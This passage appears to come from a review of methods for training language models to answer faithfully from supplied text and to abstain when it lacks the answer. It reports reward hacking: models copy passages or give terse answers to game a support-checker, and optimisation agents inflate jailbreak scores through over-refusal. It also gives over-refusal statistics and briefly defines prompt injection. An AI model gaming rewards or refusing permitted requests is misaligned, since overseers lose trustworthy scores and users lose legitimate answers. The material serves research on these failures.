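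A model that reads either sentence without the notice will reply "roof repairs", so both earn all three points. If every output in the group earns three points, the training makes the answer with the invented storm neither more nor less likely. If some outputs earn fewer points for other reasons, the training makes that answer more likely. The reward discourages an invented detail only if it leads to the wrong short answer, as "for new carpets" would.

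CANOE nevertheless reduced unsupported statements on XSum, so the model must have learned something the reward did not directly require. Perhaps practice at relying on the passage for the short answer also affected the long answer. That effect is indirect, so there is less reason to expect it on every kind of document.

The rewards also don't score the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a reward for task performance alone raised the task score of a small Qwen3 model but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6, as scored by one judge model. Scores from a second judge model showed a similar drop. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both the task score and the reasoning. The training method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) likewise scores individual sentences of the reasoning when the final answer is correct. Faithful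 reasoning matters most when readers rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Text that lacks the answer and text that is false

Every training passage is supposed to contain the answer. A model that replies that the passage doesn't give it loses the accuracy point and very probably the proxy point too, so its output scores lower than any correct answer in its group. That is right for these items, because abstaining would be over-refusal. But the training has no items on which abstaining is correct, so a model could learn to treat every passage as containing an answer. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for abstaining when the context is insufficient.

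CANOE's tests would not reveal this problem. Si and colleagues left out the unanswerable part of *FaithEval*, and most of their short tests always include the answer in the context. FollowRAG's retrieved passages sometimes lack the answer, but the scoring counts only correct answers, so a lucky guess scores higher than declining to answer.

An example from Si and colleagues suggests that the worry is real. The question is what Greeks say when they break plates. Without CANOE training, Qwen-2.5-7B replied that the passages do not mention it, which Si and colleagues mark as wrong. The CANOE version cited an episode of an American sitcom in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and concluded that this "might be" a Greek expression. It added that people often use the word to express joy or approval. Si and colleagues count this response as faithful, and the guess about Greece is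 correct. But a reader who wanted only what the passages say about Greek custom might have preferred the first reply.

The counterfactual items could also make the model less accurate when it answers without a passage, because they reward it for repeating a passage's false claims, such as that wood is magnetic. Si and colleagues tested for this by asking the *FaithEval* questions without any passage, and found that the trained model answered about as accurately as before training.

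That result addresses only part of the objection, because a model can keep its knowledge and still repeat a false statement from a text without comment. The proxy reward may even discourage the model from pointing out the error. If the long answer is "The passage says South Korea, but Super Mario comes from Japan", the model may answer "Japan" on the second reading and lose the proxy point.

### Rewards that check each claim

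Later methods try to score everything the model writes. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model play three roles. The solver answers a question from retrieved documents. The proposer turns the claims in that answer into small questions with answers. The checker then answers the small questions from the documents without seeing the solver's response. The reward is 0 if all the checker's answers match the proposer's and −1 if any differ.

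In the library example, the proposer might generate the question "What damaged the roof tiles?" with the answer "a winter storm". The checker would find no answer in the notice, and the whole response would lose its reward because of the mismatch. Li and colleagues concentrated on numbers and quantities, so their version would be more likely to catch a wrong number of weeks than an invented storm.

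A judge model found 55.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses consistent with their sources before MARCH training and about 75% after, averaged over RAGTruth and another test, FaithBench. On the FACTS Grounding prompts, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% with biomedical training questions and to 80.1% with general ones. Training required only questions and documents, not correct answers.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and used the test sets to choose which version to report, taking the one with the highest average score. They also give two different scores for the untrained model on one part of RAGTruth, 48.67% and 28.67%. Because they used their own judge model for the FACTS prompts, the 85.2% cannot be compared with the benchmark's official scores.

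In one of their ablations, changing the rewards from −1 and 0 to 0 and 1 lowered the average score from 59.1 to 50.4. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which responses are better, so the nearly nine-point drop must come from details of the training process or from chance. This is a reason for caution about small differences between reward designs.

A reward can also do without a checker. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much the key document raises the probability of the response. In simplified form, the reward is

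$$\frac{\log P(y\mid q,D)-\log P(y\mid q,D\setminus d^{*})}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $y$ is the response, $q$ the question, $D$ the set of documents, $d^{*}$ the supporting document whose removal lowers the probability most, and $T$ the number of tokens. Suppose a nine-token answer has a difference of 12 in the numerator, for a reward of 4. If the model adds seven tokens about a storm that the document makes no more likely, the numerator stays at 12 and the reward drops to 3. So the reward penalises the invented clause, although only mildly.

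Tan and colleagues recognised that a model can be "faithfully wrong" when the document is wrong. Their preferred version keeps the reward if the answer is correct and sets it to zero otherwise. CANOE does the opposite and treats the passage as the authority even when it is false. Models trained with the document-based reward scored over three points higher than comparable models on a faithfulness test, a much smaller gain than those reported for MARCH.

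### How models exploit a support-checker

Rewarding a model for every supported sentence leads to the same kind of copying that plain GRPO produced on CANOE's questions. Pham, Vu and colleagues (*Copying Is Not Grounding*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of sentences in its answer that a checker found supported. They then tried two common remedies, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

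| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied word for word | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with the reward alone produced nearly perfect scores and 14-word answers. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled refusals. With the copying penalty, the model refused to answer most questions.

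Copying pays because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. If a share $\rho$ of the sentences are copied, and copied and original sentences have support rates $s_c$ and $s_a$, the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

Human annotators of RAGTruth found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support. At those rates, a model that raises its share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% lifts its reward from about 0.91 to 0.96, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) reports a worse decline with a strong checker reward in biomedical question answering. The models first gave extremely short answers, then avoided searches, and finally produced broken language.

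Pham and colleagues changed the criteria for the reward. Their method, *authored-sentence credit*, rewards a sentence only if it passes three tests. Fewer than half of its words may be in runs of five or more words copied from the passages. The question alone must not be enough to support it. The checker must find that the passages support it, and the reward increases with the checker's confidence.

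For the library question, "The work will take six weeks" gets no credit because it is copied, "The library is closing" because it repeats information in the question, and the sentence about the storm because the notice doesn't support it. "It should reopen in mid-April" gets credit if the checker can follow the inference. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of sampled answers, so an invented sentence doesn't benefit from appearing in an otherwise good answer.

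Pham and colleagues trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Counting only sentences the models wrote themselves, the share that was unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average error rate fell from 4.65% to 2.87% while supported sentences rose from 2.17 to 3.04 per answer, so the model did not improve by saying less.

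Human readers confirmed the improvement on a sample of 250 questions. They found 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This relative fall of about a quarter is smaller than the automatic judge's median, but it doesn't depend on any automatic checker. Two judge models rated the trained models' answers about equal in quality to those of the original models.

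Authored-sentence credit is the best supported of the later methods, because Pham and colleagues measured the ways a model could cheat and had people check the result. They trained on real questions and had to run a checker at every step, so they lost the advantage of CANOE's exact check, which takes little compute. The method also shares CANOE's weakness on unanswerable questions. Qwen3.5-9B declined 4.9% of questions before training and 0.2% afterwards, and when the passages did not contain the answer, the judge preferred the untrained models' refusals.

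## Training models to say that the text lacks the answer

Authored-sentence credit rewards only sentences that answer the question, which is probably why Qwen3.5-9B almost stopped declining questions after that training. A model learns to abstain only if abstaining earns more reward than guessing.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns $-p$. If the model's best answer has a chance $q$ of being correct, answering earns on average

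$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)(-p)=q(1+p)-p.$$

Answering pays when this exceeds $r$, that is, when

$$q>\frac{r+p}{1+p}.$$

| Reward for abstaining ($r$) | Penalty for a wrong answer ($p$) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |

The notice about the branch library does not give the cost of the repairs. A model that guesses a round figure might be right one time in a hundred. With $r=p=0$, the guess scores 0.01 points on average, which is more than the 0 points for abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the same guess loses 0.98 points on average.

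A reward of 0.5 for abstaining, with no penalty for mistakes, also gives a threshold of 50%. For GRPO, this reward is equivalent to the one in the second row of the table, because doubling every score and subtracting 1 converts the first into the second and leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues applied this reasoning to the tests that developers use to rank models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite containing a fabrication. A model that never guesses will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that always does. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change this as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Retrieval does not remove the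 incentive either, because a search can fail to find the answer.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes, with 0 points for abstaining. Setting $r=0$ in the formula above gives this penalty. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.) The argument shows what a score-maximising model would do, but it does not measure how much of the fabrication in current models comes from this incentive.

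In Joren and colleagues' tests, models correctly answered up to 62% of questions whose context was insufficient. If a model is right that often and cannot predict which answers will be right, its best policy under a penalty of 1 is still to answer every question. A reward that teaches a model to stay within the text must therefore depend on whether the context is sufficient, as well as on whether the answer is correct.

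### Preference pairs for answering and refusing

Song, Sim and colleagues took this approach with a method called Trust-Align in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They count a question as answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Otherwise, they treat a refusal as the only right response, even if the model knows the answer.

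The training data consist of 19,000 pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation. Song and colleagues started with about 10,000 questions from the datasets ASQA, QAMPARI (whose questions have many answers) and ELI5 (whose questions call for explanations). They combined each question with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents, which gave about 70,000 prompts. For the unanswerable prompts, they chose documents that resembled the supporting ones but did not help answer the question.

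GPT-4 wrote the better response to each answerable prompt by joining the reference claims and adding citations. For unanswerable prompts, the better response was a fixed apology saying that the search results contained no answer. The worse responses came from a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights, which made mistakes on about 41,000 of the prompts. It answered 13,067 prompts that it should have refused and refused 8,786 that it should have answered, so the data can train a model against both errors. Song and colleagues kept roughly the worst half of the faulty responses.

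The paper's main comparison is with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources better but does not teach them to refuse. The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8b, calculated from the published answer rates and refusal scores.

| Test set | Answerable questions refused: FRONT | Answerable questions refused: Trust-Align | Unanswerable questions answered: FRONT | Unanswerable questions answered: Trust-Align |
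|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.2% | 32% | 98% | 35% |
| QAMPARI | 0% | 50% | 100% | 11% |
| ELI5 | 0% | 65% | 99% | 10% |

The model trained with FRONT answered almost everything. Trust-Align prevented most of the unsupported answers, but the model trained with it refused between a third and two-thirds of the questions it could have answered. Song and colleagues report that a combined score for refusals, correct answers and citations rose by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5. More than 70% of the test questions in QAMPARI and ELI5 are unanswerable, which favors a model that refuses often.

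Some of these refusals may be defensible, because a context counts as sufficient if it supports just one of the reference claims. A model might decline to explain something when the documents contain only a third of the explanation, which could account for part of the 65% on ELI5.

The balance between answering and declining also differed between models. After Trust-Align, LLaMA-3.2-3b answered 89.0% of the answerable ASQA questions, compared with 98.7% after FRONT, but also about 58% of the unanswerable ones. Prompting was even less predictable. With two worked examples in the prompt and no training, LLaMA-3-8b answered only 1.5% of all ASQA questions and none from ELI5, while LLaMA-3.2-1b answered 88.4% of the ELI5 questions. Trust-Align made LLaMA-3-8b answer far more often than prompting did.

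The preference pairs, which set better responses against worse ones, seem to matter little for learning when to refuse. When Song and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone, LLaMA-3-8b got slightly higher refusal scores than with the full method on all three test sets, for instance 66.1 against 65.5 on ASQA. The preference pairs mainly improved the citations. The unanswerable prompts were essential for learning to refuse. Without them in the training data, LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-3-8b answered every question on ASQA.

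### Judging the evidence before answering

*GRACE*, by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (January 2026), describes a reinforcement-learning method that scores the decision to answer separately from the answer. (It is unrelated to the study of reasoning steps that has the same acronym.) The model first decides whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they are, it copies out the key sentences and then answers. If not, it says so, and may still offer a guess from memory with a warning. The guess gets no reward, so the training doesn't encourage the model to rely on memory.

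The reward has three stages, and a failure at one stage ends the scoring:

1. An output in the required format earns 0.5. Any other output earns 0 in total.
2. A correct decision about whether the passages are sufficient earns 1 more.
3. If the passages are sufficient and the model has decided to answer, it earns a further amount for how closely its evidence and its answer match the reference texts.

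When the question is how much the roof repairs cost, a made-up figure presented with evidence would earn a reward of 0.5, and a statement that the notice does not give the answer would earn 1.5. When the question is why the library is closing, that statement would earn only 0.5, while copying the sentence about roof repairs and answering correctly would earn 1.5 plus the third-stage reward.

This reward also implies a threshold. Let $s$ be the chance that the passages are sufficient and $c$ the expected third-stage reward. Choosing to answer earns $0.5+s(1+c)$ on average, and declaring the evidence insufficient earns $0.5+(1-s)$. Answering therefore pays when

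$$s>\frac{1}{2+c}.$$

If $c$ is 1, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the passages have more than a one-in-three chance of being sufficient, so the reward somewhat favours answering.

To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues ran five retrievers on the same questions. One always returns the supporting passages, one returns random passages, and the other three use keywords, vectors, or vectors followed by a second ranking step. For each retriever, a program made sure that half of the questions had the passages needed to answer them, adding any that the retriever had missed. For the other half, it replaced the supporting passages with distracting ones. Passages from good retrievers look relevant even when the key fact is missing, so checking whether they are on the right subject is not enough to tell whether they contain the answer. The method assumes that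 no other passage contains the answer, which may not always be true.

Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. A judge model scored the answers. One baseline, ARENA, is a reinforcement-learning method whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence.

| Model | QASPER: correct when answerable | QASPER: abstained when evidence was missing | HotpotQA: correct when answerable | HotpotQA: abstained when evidence was missing |
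|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted only | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

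The clearest improvement is on QASPER, where both models abstained correctly on about three-quarters of the questions with missing evidence. But Qwen3-4B scored 4.6 points lower on answerable questions. Most QASPER test questions are answerable, so its overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, from 72.5% to 74.4%. On HotpotQA, overall accuracy rose by 3.4 points and correct abstentions rose from 60.8% to 66.2%. The rise in abstentions could be due to chance, because the test has only 204 questions with missing evidence.

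Llama-3.1-8B changed in the opposite direction on HotpotQA. Before training, it refused far too often and got only 27.4% of the answerable questions right. Afterwards, it answered most of those correctly but abstained on fewer than half of the questions with missing evidence. Training that rewards both correct answers and correct abstentions can reduce excessive caution as well as make models more cautious, but in this case it left the model too willing to answer.

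Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did worse than GRACE on nearly every reported score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their supervised targets, which contained no reasoning, taught the model answer templates rather than how to judge evidence.

One ablation replaced the varied retrievers with a simpler scheme, in which sufficient contexts contained no distracting passages and insufficient ones contained only distracting passages. Correct abstentions by Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA fell from 66.2% to 59.8%, a drop that could again be due to chance. The overlap between the model's evidence and the reference evidence fell much further, from 70.4% to 45.4%. The harder data from the varied retrievers evidently taught the model to find the right sentence among similar ones.

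GRACE used about 2,000 to 2,600 labelled questions for each data set, far fewer than Trust-Align's 19,000 pairs. But each question needs labels marking the exact supporting sentences, and few data sets have them. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

### Missing information without retrieved text

Two other methods from 2026 reward abstention, but their reinforcement learning does not use retrieved text. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematical problems, about 30% of which lack information needed to solve them. For example, a problem might ask for $x^2+y$ without defining $y$. Replying "I don't know" to such a problem earns 0.3 points, and correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7. A small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference, so this part of the reward is not rule-based.

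Before reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples from several fields. After both stages, the model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4%. It both abstained and correctly explained what was missing on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. A good explanation lets the reader supply the missing information or see that the model has misread the question.

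Prompting alone can produce much of the rise in abstention. When Liang and colleagues put five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. It also wrongly abstained on 23.2% of the answerable ones, compared with 20.4% for the trained model, and answered fewer of them correctly than the trained model did.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that a model must answer from memory. It starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The method estimates how hard a question is from the group of responses that GRPO samples for it. It calculates $\hat p$, the share of attempted answers that are correct, and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every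 abstention in the group. With one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.2, so the method adds 0.6 to the advantage of each abstention.

Pan and colleagues present this as a replacement for a fixed threshold, but the added term is positive below 50% and negative above it, so it strengthens the incentives to abstain and to answer without moving the point where abstaining starts to yield more reward. The results are close to those of the unmodified reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method did better on 17 of 31 test sets, about what chance would produce, and each model had only one training run. The claim that the method scores best in five of six categories holds only if one pools the results of two models and counts ties as best scores. Pan and colleagues leave retrieved text to future work.

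### The price of abstention

Over-refusal follows from the same arithmetic as guessing. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, suppose a model estimates that a problem has a probability $u$ of being unanswerable and that it would solve the problem half the time otherwise. Answering then scores $(1-u)/2$ on average. If a correct abstention scores the full point and a wrong one loses nothing, abstaining scores $u$ on average, which is higher when $u$ exceeds $1/3$. If a wrong abstention loses 1 point, abstaining scores $u-(1-u)$ on average, which is higher only when $u$ exceeds $3/5$.

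The experiments agree with the broad prediction. All figures are percentages on Liang and colleagues' own test set.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrongly abstained | Unanswerable: correctly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty for wrong abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
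| Penalty of 1, no unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Without the penalty, the model wrongly abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions. The penalty reduced this to about a fifth, but the model also lost some correct abstentions. The larger of the two penalties was predicted to reduce correct abstentions more than the smaller one, but it did not. The difference between the two may be noise.

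Teaching the model to abstain lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by about ten points, since the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% (last row). A comparison with the untrained model hides this loss, because accuracy still rose by 8.4 points after abstention training.

The last row also shows how strongly the result depends on the mix of training questions. A model trained only on answerable questions learns to answer even when the text lacks the answer, as in Song and colleagues' experiment without refusals. Less extreme changes to the mix may matter less. When Zhao and colleagues used the retrieved passages as they were, without balancing sufficient and insufficient contexts, correct abstentions on HotpotQA barely changed if the retriever was the same in training and testing. With a different retriever at test time, they were 2.4 points lower. None of these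 studies varied the share of unanswerable questions in small steps, so they do not show which share is best.

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in actual use matters at least as much, because abstention precision depends on it. If 50 of 1,000 user questions were unanswerable and LLaMA-3-8b refused at the rates it showed on ASQA after Trust-Align, nine out of ten refusals would be mistakes. That might be acceptable in a legal search tool, but most users would probably stop trusting the refusals.

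Ordinary reinforcement learning can create the opposite problem. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, ARENA training lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of correct abstention from 42.2% to 20.7% on QASPER and from 60.8% to 38.7% on HotpotQA. The model's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions hardly changed. The formula predicts this result when neither abstentions nor mistakes affect the reward. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the effect a "hallucination tax", in which models trained by reinforcement learning invent missing conditions to reach an answer.

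Supervised training can also make a model abstain too often. In tests by An and Xu, this happened to Llama3-8B after R-Tuning, which relabels questions a model gets wrong with an admission of ignorance or doubt. On TriviaQA, again without a context, R-Tuning cut the model's accuracy from 68.4% to 26.3%.

### Ways to limit over-refusal

An and Xu's own method reduces this loss with a more specific signal. The model gives ten answers to a question and marks each as "sure" or "unsure". A program groups the answers by meaning. "Sure" earns a reward if at least five of the ten answers agree, and "unsure" earns one if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages consistent but false ones. With this method, Llama3-8B kept an accuracy of 61.7% on TriviaQA. Agreement is a less reliable guide for answers from a document, because a model may give the same answer from memory all ten times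 even if the document doesn't contain it.

Another reply is to reduce what the reader loses when the model abstains. GRACE allows a labelled guess, so someone who wants the most likely answer can still have it. The output then includes material from outside the text, but the model warns the reader of this. The warning helps only if readers notice it and other software does not remove it.

Kalai and colleagues' explicit thresholds would let the same model serve different users. A lawyer could ask for answers only above 90% confidence, and a casual reader could accept 50%. A tester could then check whether the error rate falls as the stated threshold rises. The training methods described here fix the balance between answering and abstaining in the reward, so a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the model. When the model answers from a supplied text, the instruction would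 also have to specify confidence that the text supports the answer, since a model can be sure of a fact that the text omits.

### Developers' reports on deployed models

Companies that release large models also report training of this kind. In its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), which covers the model's safety tests, OpenAI describes training the model on tasks that cannot be completed and testing it with broken browsing tools or missing inputs. These situations resemble a context without the answer. If a search tool returns only an error, an honest model reports the failure instead of inventing the contents of a web page.

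A lower rate of invention than in an earlier model does not show that training on impossible tasks was the cause, because successive models usually also differ in their training data, size, reasoning and default instructions, any of which could change the result. Tests that closely resemble the training tasks also reveal little about how the model handles ordinary documents. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the impossible tasks and one without, and test both on possible tasks as well. Song and colleagues and Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable items in this way, but only with models of up to 8 billion weights.

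In Liang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, abstained less often on unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3 on all three test sets. At the largest gap, R1 abstained on 9.1% of these questions and V3 on 31.2%. This fits the evidence from ARENA. Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation, but R1 also had other additional training that could have caused the difference.

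The choice of test can reverse a ranking, so a developer that reported only one test could make the same model look like the best or the worst. Pan and colleagues tested three commercial models from late 2025 on questions that called for abstention. On questions that depend on up-to-date information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 73.2% of the time, GPT-5.2 35.7% and Gemini 3 19.6%. On questions with false premises, the order was reversed, with Gemini 3 at 66.7%, GPT-5.2 at 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55.6%. The samples were small, and the questions came without retrieved documents.

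## Results on tests kept out of training

Most of the gains described so far come from tests that a method's developers chose, and some developers also used those tests to make decisions. Jones and colleagues chose their settings using search queries from MS MARCO, and Li and colleagues used test scores to decide which version of their MARCH model to report. A test is better evidence if its results could not influence the training or the choice of method. Two studies from the second half of 2026 used such tests. In one, researchers hid a benchmark from AI agents searching for a training method. In the other, researchers tested earlier teams' released models on new questions about a video game.

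### AI agents that search for a training method

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. (This Chen is not the lead author of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.) One kind was hallucination, defined as making claims that a provided source does not support. The agents tried to correct it in Llama-3.2-3B.

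Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of everything the group had tried, then wrote a program to train the model. A monitor checked the program before it could run. Training could take about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. The rules banned benchmark data and any training text written by the agent or a larger model, so the small model could not improve by imitating a stronger one.

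The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score, but they never saw the test questions. The five tests were RAGTruth, two sets of claims from LLM-AggreFact, and a multi-turn version of each benchmark. For RAGTruth, the model writes an answer from a source, and a trained detector looks for unsupported claims and checks that the answer is useful. For LLM-AggreFact, the model judges whether a text supports a claim. The agents were also told that the model must not abandon a correct verdict under pressure, which is presumably what the multi-turn versions test.

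For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. The total for $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean of these shares:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad \text{total}=\Big(\prod_{b} c_b\Big)^{1/n}.$$

The untrained model scored 0.577 on RAGTruth, which left a gap of 0.423 to a perfect score of 1. A method that raised the score to 0.70 would close 0.123 of that gap, or 29%. If a method closed half the gap on four benchmarks but only 5% on the fifth, its total would be about 32%, while an ordinary average would be 41%. If its score on any benchmark stayed at the baseline or fell below it, the total would be zero, however well the method did on the others.

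The agents tried 200 methods for reducing hallucination, and the best one scored 40%. This was the third-lowest result among the ten behaviours. The results ranged from 26% for agreeing with users' false beliefs to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. The total score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the best method for hallucination improved all five, including the two on which the model writes its own answers.

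The 40% is probably somewhat too high, because the best of 200 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The benchmarks average about 200 examples each, so a RAGTruth score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 3 points, nearly 8% of the gap. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their comparison with human researchers, whose ideas did less well than the agents' best methods. That comparison covered seven of the ten behaviours, not including hallucination.

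The paper fully describes the winning method for deception but not the one for hallucination. Its breakdown of all the methods shows that about 88% of those tried for hallucination relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, typically with around 2,800 examples. In the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks they were not trained on. To protect against this, the agents could discard any method that failed on one of the five benchmarks, and 63% of all their methods, across the ten behaviours, included something to keep the model close to its original state, such as a KL penalty or ordinary instruction data. Without a description of the winning method for hallucination, we cannot tell whether it depended on either protection.

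### The hidden benchmark, the audit and the larger model

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark, SummEdits, from the agents. It tests whether a model can tell if a summary is consistent with a document. For the notice about the branch library and the summary "The branch closes on 3 March for ten weeks", the correct answer is that they are inconsistent. The model trained with the top method on the hallucination leaderboard beat the untrained model on SummEdits. The paper plots this result without giving the scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

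SummEdits tests only whether a model can check a summary. A model might get better at noticing a wrong number in someone else's summary and still add an invented event when it writes its own. Three of the five scored benchmarks also involve judging claims, so SummEdits uses new documents to test a task that the agents were already optimising. The evidence about writing comes from RAGTruth, which was not hidden, and from a detector. The paper does not report the detector's error rate on these answers.

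A second test, using the auditing program Petri, did look at what the model writes. In Petri, one language model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge then scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and judged them. Scores run from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour, and depend on the worst thing the model does in the conversation. Chen and colleagues ran audits of one, three and five turns. They report that the trained models did better than the untrained ones for "almost every" combination of behaviour and conversation length, but they do not list the exceptions or give the scores for hallucination.

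Chen and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, which is 2.7 times as large, and found that the improvement on SummEdits remained. This shows that the method works at another size, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the same benchmark had helped to select the method. They had chosen the leading method with the highest SummEdits score to audit and to try on the larger model. They say that SummEdits therefore served as a validation set for that choice, and that the audit was the real test.

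### A loss in following instructions

Each method also had to pass a general ability check of 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 IFEval prompts. IFEval measures whether a response meets every checkable instruction in the prompt, such as a length limit. Scores for knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for a group of five behaviours that includes hallucination.

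None of these methods failed the check, because a model failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's. Suppose the untrained model obeys 70% of the 200 prompts and the trained one 58%. Their intervals, about 63.6% to 76.4% and 51.2% to 64.8%, overlap slightly, so the method passes. Yet the 12-point drop would be significant in a direct test of the difference, at about 2.5 standard errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse, since it misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

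Scores fell for all ten behaviours, which is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. However, the ten tests used the same prompts, so they are not fully independent. The loss matters for grounded answers because a request for one can include other instructions. If someone asks for a summary of a contract in under 100 words, based only on its text, a model that keeps to the text but ignores the limit is only partly better than before.

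### Training towards a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues scored several benchmarks at once because they expected a method tuned to one of them to work only there. They tested this on two behaviours other than hallucination. The first was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. A team of agents that saw scores from only one benchmark produced a method that closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

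On InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection, the method closed 69.4% of the gap. The paper includes this figure in its chart of these results but does not discuss it in the text. Someone who had checked the method only on this hidden benchmark would have concluded that it generalised very well.

The other behaviour was giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model help with something harmful. Three teams each worked towards a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On three benchmarks that each team had not seen, the winning methods changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each case, one of the three scores rose and two fell.

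Some agents also found that refusing more requests raised the score. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. The worst of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger model, the highest-scoring version also refused too many harmless requests. It scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable version. For hallucination, the equivalent shortcut is to say that the text does not contain the answer.

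### Two released methods on new questions

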